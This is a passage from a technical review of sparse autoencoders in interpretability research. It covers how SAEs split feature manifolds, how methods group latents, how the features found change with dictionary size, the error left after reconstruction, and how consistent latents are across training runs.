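The second reason is the L1 penalty, which applies even when enough latents are allowed to be active. On a circle of radius 1, four latents at the compass points can reconstruct every point perfectly, with values that add up to 1.27 on average. Eight latents can do the same with values that add up to 1.05, and sixteen with 1.01, so the penalty favours the larger set. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, adding any new direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the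 average loss unless the penalty is too strong. This holds even if the existing directions already span the subspace. Their proof assumes ideal latent values for each input, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

A synthetic experiment shows this shortage of active latents in TopK SAEs. Each activation contained four features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. When 64 latents could be active per input, the SAE used about 32 in total to represent a 16-dimensional feature. When only 32 could be active, it used about 647, and the explained variance within the feature's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. The SAE still used only about 23 latents for a 12-dimensional feature, presumably because smaller features left some of the active latents unused. The number of latents in a dictionary can therefore be a poor guide to how many features the SAE has found.

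### Each type of SAE suits a different geometry

An SAE's type affects how it divides a feature and whether it can isolate the feature at all. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, which can separate one weekday from the others on a circle but can't isolate a cluster near the origin surrounded by other clusters further out.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with points in a plane, grouped into clusters that each stood for one concept. They scored latents by F1, which reaches 1 if a latent is active on all points of a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK SAEs did only moderately well on both.

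TopK SAEs performed worse in a second experiment, with five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. They explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs performed better because they can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

These differences also appear on real activations. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points around the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B and coloured each by its most active latent. A TopK SAE divided the space into angular sectors, while an SAE with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries. Different divisions can therefore reflect the same underlying circle. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs.

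SpaDE is an SAE whose latents respond to the distance between the activation and a learned point. It sets many latent values to zero and makes the rest add up to one. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly, and on images from ten categories its best latents matched the categories more closely than those of the other SAEs. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and those tests used concepts that exclude one another. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, possibly because latent values with a fixed total are better suited to choosing between concepts than to adding up many features.

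### The model may divide the curve differently

Dividing a curve into pieces is a problem mainly if the model uses different pieces. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes how this could happen. In its hypothetical example, a curve winds through ten dimensions of an activation space, and an SAE covers it with 500 latents, each active on a tiny segment. The model's later layers instead read 100 directions, which are coarser than the SAE's latents along most of the curve but much finer on a few segments that matter for the model's predictions.

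Both dictionaries are sparse and describe the curve, but most directions in one have no counterpart in the other. The SAE places its latents where they reduce reconstruction error, and the activations contain no information about which segments matter later. Someone who studied the 500 latents might not notice that they belong to one curve. The post mentions a real case of a curve divided among latents, in SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer. The model uses that curve to encode a token's position in the text.

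A commenter replied that an SAE would still have found the right underlying concepts, only broken down differently, and that researchers could work out the model's own breakdown from its later computations. Apollo answered that the same is true of individual neurons, which also contain all the information. Working out the model's own breakdown is the whole task, and an SAE that doesn't do this has not found the model's features.

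The weekday experiments partly address this problem because they tested how changing the activation affected the output. Mistral's answers depended on the angle, which supports describing the feature as a circle rather than as seven unrelated latents. But such a test requires a task that depends on the feature and a researcher who already suspects its shape.

### Grouping latents after training

The simplest remedy is to keep the SAE and group the latents that represent the same manifold. This assumes that those latents have something detectable in common. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is unreliable, because the directions may be almost perpendicular for latents in a compact capture or for latents that cover distant parts of a curve.

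Their alternative uses only which latents are active. It fits an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which each latent $i$ has a state $s_i$ of +1 (active) or −1 (inactive). The states of the other latents then determine the odds that latent $i$ is active:

$$\log \frac{P(s_i = +1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. Compact capture should produce positive couplings because the latents are active together. Shattering should produce negative couplings because the latents exclude one another, and dilution should produce a mixture.

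In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure of how often one latent is active given that another is also separated them, but cosines between decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues, however, found that cosines produced interesting groups while a measure of shared activity didn't. Their measure counts only overlap, so it would miss latents that exclude each other, which may explain part of the difference.

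The Ising method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several parts of a manifold, or to several manifolds, make the couplings less distinct.

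### Giving each latent several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) replaces each latent with a block of several decoder directions. The encoder computes a short vector for every block and keeps the blocks with the longest vectors. SASA has no sparsity penalty within a block, so a circle can use two or three coordinates while counting as only one active block. Training also penalizes blocks for using more dimensions than they need.

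SASA assumes that features lie in flat, nearly perpendicular subspaces and that only a few features are active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature in one block. They do not prove this for several features active together.

SASA was compared with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Each had the same number of decoder directions and 120 active values per token, which in SASA came from 20 active blocks of six values each. The "concept families" in the table are ten categories such as weekdays, countries and colours.

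| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserving the model's next-token predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

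The third row is the most relevant to feature manifolds, since it tests whether the unit that detects weekdays also distinguishes them. Each method could use at most six decoder directions. When the limit was raised to 24, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%, so ordinary latents contain much of the same information, but it is spread across more of them. SASA's advantage on first letters also depends on the settings, since BatchTopK had slightly less absorption with 60 active values.

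In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the twelve months within one block formed a complete ring in calendar order. Removing that block's subspace from the activation lowered the model's probability of naming a month from 86% to 41%. This shows that the block matters for naming a month, but the experiment didn't test whether moving around the ring changes which month the model names.

A block can also hold more than one feature. One block in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Finding the right subspace doesn't identify meaningful axes within it, so Dalili and Mahdavi still rely largely on inspecting plots by eye.

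### Latents that measure squares

A bilinear autoencoder makes the latents themselves nonlinear. In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the value of a latent is a weighted sum of squared projections:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j \,(v_j^\top x)^2$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane of the weekday circle and both weights are 1, $z$ is the squared radius. This is the same for every day of the week, so one latent can detect weekdays in general. Plotting the activation along $v_1$ and $v_2$ then shows which day it is. An ordinary latent can't do this, because a weighted sum of plain projections is a projection onto another direction.

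Squaring removes the sign, so these latents have the same values for an activation and its exact opposite. That is useful if both ends of a direction represent one concept, but not if they mean different things. The autoencoder also reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in the activation, instead of the entries themselves. Using it therefore means assuming that each activation is made up of a few patterns of entries that vary together.

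Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Reconstruction error was highest when each latent used a single squared projection, lower when each combined a few, and lowest when latents were unrestricted. This order is weak evidence for feature manifolds, because each version includes the previous one as a special case and should do at least as well if training succeeds.

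The number of dimensions the latents used is more informative. When training allowed each latent only a few projections, five dimensions captured most of what a typical latent measured. Many latents needed only one dimension, and a long tail needed more. Without the restriction, most latents used many dimensions. Low-dimensional shapes therefore appeared only when the design required them, much as sparse latents appear when an SAE's loss enforces sparsity.

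In some suggestive plots, one latent places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. But autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty agreed on just 15–50% of their individual latents, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet removed or changed any of these latents to test the effect on the model's output.

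## How the features found change with dictionary size

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size before training, without knowing how many features the model has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses the distinction between these two numbers. Enlarging the dictionary adds latents, but it also changes the ones found with a smaller dictionary. If SAEs found the model's own features, a larger dictionary should only add more of them, until it contained them all.

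### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues called this effect feature splitting in their 2023 study of a one-layer language model. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. The researchers could not make sense of the third until they decoded the strings and saw that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text.

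The narrower latents reflected real differences in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a token made of digits. The digit latent accordingly gave digits a much lower score as the next token. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured continuations such as "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". One dictionary had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts.

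Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarises each cluster with a few broader latents. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter little, since a small dictionary would describe the same features in less detail. In their own results, however, latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew, so the broad and narrow latents did not form a tree.

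The conjecture also has a theoretical problem. For any given reconstruction, the L1 penalty is lowest when a single latent points in its direction, as with "blue square", and a large enough dictionary can include such a latent for every case.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyzes ideal dictionary learning, which ignores the limits of a one-pass encoder. It concludes that as the dictionary grows, its categories become finer until each ray of data (a set of all activations that differ only in length) has its own latent. These latents would be the model's features only if the model had a separate feature for every ray.

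Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when some other latent is. A latent for all base64 therefore can't coexist with one for base64 digits, even if the model represents both. If a large dictionary lacks the broad latent, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the broad feature. Real SAEs satisfied Dorrell's conditions on their training data and increasingly violated them on data less like it, so the theory seems to describe training in practice reasonably well.

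### Rare concepts

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones miss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes, with no similar latents nearby in the smallest.

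Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. To see which concepts get a latent, they took 100–200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The more often a name occurred in the training text, the more likely the dictionary was to have a latent for it. In each of the three SAEs, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

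By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Without that latent, the reconstruction can still represent the concept through a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

The rule counts only live latents because many latents never activate. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest SAE, 2% of latents were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live latents. Some of the dead latents may just activate rarely. If a concept occurs on average once in 12 million tokens, its latent has a more than 40% chance of being inactive throughout a 10-million-token sample.

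A dictionary can therefore contain far more latents than ever activate. *ELROND* (2026) reports an example from a diffusion model, a kind of model used mainly to generate images. Its SAEs decomposed 50,000 gradients related to the concept "monster". When the dictionary grew 32-fold, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that activated at least once grew only about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228. This may be due more to the small number of training examples than to a lack of further directions.

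### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

A larger dictionary could reconstruct activations better because it captures new information, because it contains finer versions of old latents, or both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to distinguish these two causes. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

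An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over latents, so one can insert a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one by adding its term to the sum. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information and the sum now counts it twice.

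Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper compared decoder directions instead. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For the two smallest SAEs, this threshold predicted fairly well whether inserting a latent would lower the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the first.

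One novel latent in the larger SAE responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average. The smaller SAE therefore does worse on inputs for which it has no suitable latent, as expected if it is missing features.

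Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The complete larger SAE had 18% lower error than the smaller one, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

Leask and colleagues also replaced old latents with their counterparts in the larger SAE. They linked latents across the two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but had mixed effects on the error. By alternating between adding novel latents and making these swaps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. They did the same between two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where the best threshold was 0.4. The number of novel latents therefore depends on a cutoff that has to be tuned for each model.

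Some linked groups were splits, containing one old latent and several narrower new ones. In others, a single new latent resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. A sparsity penalty encourages this kind of composition, and it would explain why Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge.

These changes are much larger than the differences between SAEs of equal size, for which Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match.

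### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

If the latents of a large SAE are composed, it should be possible to break them into parts. To do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. Korznikov and colleagues later used the same kind of SAE to measure composition.

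The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into ones for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents for "rugby" included sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R.

To check that such parts were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

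The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance among the decoder directions, much more than chance would produce. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. The meta-SAE still leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so the parts listed for "Einstein" do not fully account for it.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A large dictionary is therefore partly built from the directions of a smaller one. Both composition and splitting would produce this result. In the case of splitting, dozens of narrow latents for "the" would share a component that a broad "the" latent could supply.

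### Why no dictionary size is canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken down further. Novel latents show that small SAEs are not complete, and meta-latents suggest that the latents of large SAEs are not atomic. Increasing the dictionary size fixes the incompleteness but makes the latents less atomic, so they conclude that no single size yields a canonical dictionary.

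The evidence against completeness is more convincing than the evidence against atomicity, which depends on what counts as a unit. In Bushnaq's example, a meta-SAE would split the elephant direction into attributes such as size and furriness, even though the model has circuits that read the direction as a whole. Decomposing "Einstein" shows that its direction overlaps with those of related concepts, but doesn't show which directions the later layers read.

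The size of the meta-SAE is also a choice. A different number of meta-latents would presumably give different parts, so the 2,304 meta-latents are no more canonical than the latents they replace. Leask and colleagues do not claim otherwise and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They tested two fairly small language models and no SAE with millions of latents.

The researchers advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On eight text-classification datasets, dictionary size affected the accuracy of the single best latent differently for each dataset. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether this disrupted only that concept. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

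Comparisons between dictionary sizes are easy to confound. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) keeps the architecture and sparsity settings fixed so that any change can be attributed to size. But a fixed sparsity penalty does not guarantee a fixed L0. The GPT-2 SAEs all had the same penalty, yet L0 rose from 35 with 768 latents to 44 with 6,144. At larger sizes it stayed between 42 and 44, so the larger SAEs are easier to compare with one another.

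### How an SAE divides its latents among features

As a dictionary grows, each added latent can either split an old feature or capture a new one. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied which of these uses takes up more of the latents. They adapted Ari Brill's model of how neural networks improve with size.

Let feature $i$ occur in a share $p_i$ of the activations, and let the SAE use $n_i$ latents for it. Michaud and colleagues assume that every latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. This rules out composition and absorption, but it means that the losses simply add up. If $L(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present, including the sparsity penalty, the best SAE with $N$ latents minimises

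$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If features are either absent or present at a fixed strength, each needs only one latent, and more would not help. The best SAE with $N$ latents then gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, and each additional latent represents the next most common feature.

A feature manifold, whose values trace a curve or surface, can make use of many latents. To model this, suppose that the features are sorted from most to least common and that

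$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means features quickly become rarer down the list. A small $\beta$ means the loss on each feature falls slowly, so extra latents keep bringing small gains.

At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss, so the gain from one more latent must be equal for all features. This gain is $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting it to a constant and solving for $n_i$ gives

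$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of latents that the most common feature receives. The SAE stops finding features roughly where $n_i$ falls to 1. If $D$ is the number of features found, then $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$, and the total number of latents is

$$N = \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum keeps growing, in proportion to $D^{1-\gamma}$. Multiplying the sum by $\kappa = D^{\gamma}$ makes $N$ proportional to $D$, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found, just as it does for features without a manifold.

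If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number, however many terms it has. Now $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $N$, which means that each common feature keeps a constant share of the whole dictionary. The number of features found grows more slowly:

$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only $100^{0.7} \approx 25$ times as many features. With the constants included, a million latents find about 7,500 features and 100 million find about 190,000. In both cases, about a third of the latents go to the most common feature.

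A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

A value of $\beta = 0.05$ reproduces this result. With almost 100 million latents on the manifold, one more lowers the loss there by $0.05 \times (10^8)^{-1.05} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$, in units of the manifold's frequency. The three-millionth feature has a relative frequency of $(3 \times 10^6)^{-1.5} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$, so a latent for it would lower the loss by about the same amount. A latent for any rarer feature would lower the loss less than another latent on the manifold.

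### Whether real SAEs waste latents in this way

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ directly. They estimated $\beta$ by training SAEs on artificial features. The bad case occurred when the feature values covered the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. The loss then kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05.

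The result changed when the features also varied in intensity, with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. In both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss then levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a feature with $d$ dimensions, apparently one for each end of each axis. Variation in intensity is realistic, because the weekday circles in language models also grow with intensity. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the bad case.

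The levelling off probably comes from the encoder, not the loss. A ReLU latent is active wherever the projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. If all points are at distance 1 from the origin, a high threshold restricts the latent to a small patch. But to activate on a point at distance 0.5, the latent needs a threshold below 0.5, which makes it active at distance 2 on points up to 75° away from its direction. A latent that covers this range of distances can't be restricted to a narrow patch, so adding latents helps little.

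Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK SAEs, which divide the space by angle rather than distance and so could still cover a feature with many narrow latents. Their result also doesn't show that an SAE uses only a few latents per manifold in a real model, since Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B.

Another check is whether latents crowd together in real dictionaries. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be almost parallel to their neighbours'. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with 262,000 latents and found that the neighbour was always dead. Many of the live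 latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether latents had begun to cover a manifold there during training and the surplus ones then died.

In Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a larger share of latents had near-identical neighbours, though these could be duplicates. Checking for such neighbours is also less sensitive for features with more dimensions. For example, ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions have a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.94, which would not look extreme.

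The estimate of $\alpha$ is the weakest part of the analysis. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active, and measured how steeply frequency fell with rank. On logarithmic scales, the slopes were −0.74 for 16,000 latents and −0.57 for 32,000. Michaud and colleagues infer from these slopes that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the slope on these scales is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes give $\alpha = -0.26$ and $-0.43$. The derivation requires a positive $\alpha$, so these measurements cannot show that real SAEs are in the bad case.

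They don't rule it out either, because how often latents fire can differ from how often features occur. If an SAE splits a common feature among many latents, each of those latents is rare, which flattens the curve.

The researchers also estimate $\alpha$ more speculatively from how quickly language models improve with size, which gives 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. With $\beta = 0.05$, 100 times as many latents would then find about 92 or 37 times as many features, a much smaller loss than in the example above.

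Anthropic's results on rare concepts don't show whether the bad case occurs. In that case, the rarest feature found has a frequency proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which equals $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, this is almost $1/N$, the pattern that Templeton and colleagues observed. But the same pattern arises without any waste if $\alpha$ is close to zero. This corresponds to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. Templeton and colleagues suggested Zipf's law as a possible explanation.

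### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

Reconstruction improves with dictionary size, but by less and less. Among the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, the first doubling reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, and the last only from 1.21 to 1.14. Researchers describe such curves with scaling laws, formulas that predict the error from quantities such as dictionary size. Gao and colleagues fitted one to SAEs trained on a GPT-4 model. With $k$ active latents and $N$ latents in total, the error was

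$$A(k)\,N^{-a(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more latents can be active. With 50 active latents, the exponent $a$ was 0.181, so halving this term takes about 46 times as many latents. The second term, $B$, is the error that remains however large the dictionary is.

The error floor is only an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes that researchers have tried, since an unlimited dictionary would have no error. Still, it suggests that part of the activations is very hard to describe with sparse latents. Gao and colleagues speculated that this part might be dense structure that resembles noise.

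In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation. They call the part this map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

The split is useful because missing features should mostly appear in the linear part of the error. If an SAE lacks a latent for feature $i$, its error includes that feature's contribution, $z_i a_i$. When interference is low, $z_i$ is roughly a projection of the activation, so the missing contribution is roughly linear in the activation.

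The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they contain more features. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew more than tenfold. It fell somewhat in other layers, though fewer SAEs were available there.

Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a large SAE's errors well.

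To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE with 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. A language model's descriptions of its latents were also about five percentage points less accurate than those for the linear-error SAE. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features.

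However, the error affects the model's predictions. They got worse when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative method for computing the latent values. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The limits of a one-pass encoder therefore explain little of the nonlinear error, at least with the dictionaries these SAEs had learned. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the part.

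### Curvature as a source of the remaining error

Curved features are one possible source of nonlinear error. A reconstruction from $k$ active latents lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, but a curved surface bends away from any flat approximation. The gap between them grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fitted a scaling law to each layer and compared the exponents with the geometry of that layer's activations. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Larger dictionaries helped least where curvature was high. The geometry also predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than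 curves based only on a layer's position in the model did.

Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger SAEs had received more training, so the exponents partly reflect the training budget. A floor could be measured in only six layers. Within each model, it was higher in the layers with more curvature and more dimensions, but six layers is a small sample, and the two properties tend to occur together in real models.

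To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mainly determined how much error was left at the largest size, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. It is unknown whether the remaining error would vanish in a much larger dictionary. Zaher and colleagues claim only that it falls slowly over the sizes researchers can train.

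### The roles of data and sparsity

Some of the remaining error arises because an SAE can't learn features that are missing from its training data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active latents on average. They trained each SAE in the table below on 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. The last column gives the smallest set of distinct activations they tested that brought explained variance within half a percentage point of the best result.

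| Dictionary size | Best explained variance | Different activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million |

The amount of data needed doubles when the dictionary size doubles, which fits the idea that additional latents go to rarer features. If a feature occurs in a share $p$ of activations, the chance that it is missing from $U$ independent activations is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, that chance is about 14% with 20 million activations and practically zero with 160 million. Repeating the same activations doesn't help if the feature isn't among them. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that splitting may also increase the need for data, because training then needs examples of every fragment of a feature, not just enough examples to identify its subspace.

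Successive doublings of the dictionary added 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points of explained variance. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 96 SAEs that predicts a limit of 76.0% with unlimited latents and data. This limit applies only to SAEs with 32 active latents. A JumpReLU SAE with just 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, reached 76.3%. Tripling the number of active latents thus raised explained variance more than the law predicts for any increase in dictionary size. Engels and colleagues had also found that nonlinear error falls when more latents can be active. Much of the apparent limit therefore depends on how many latents the researcher allows to be active.

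Better reconstruction does not guarantee better latents either. When Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents on increasingly varied activations, absorption increased even though explained variance improved.

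## Comparisons across training runs and with random baselines

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size and sparsity, and both choices change which latents it learns. The latents could also depend on the SAE's random starting weights, or on patterns in the training text that have little to do with the model. Researchers check for these effects by changing one factor at a time.

| What changes | What should happen if the latents come from the model |
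|---|---|
| The SAE's random starting weights | The same latents return |
| The training text | Most of the latents return |
| The model's weights, replaced by random ones | The latents get worse |
| Part of the SAE, fixed at random values | The latents get worse |
| The activations, replaced by artificial ones with known features | The latents match the known features |

Passing one of these tests is not enough to show that an SAE's latents reflect how the model represents and computes. Two SAEs could find the same latents, for example, because both picked up the same regularity in the text.

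### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

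Separate training runs shared only 42% of their latents for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, for example, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. The model and the training text therefore constrain the dictionary, but more than half of it varies between runs.

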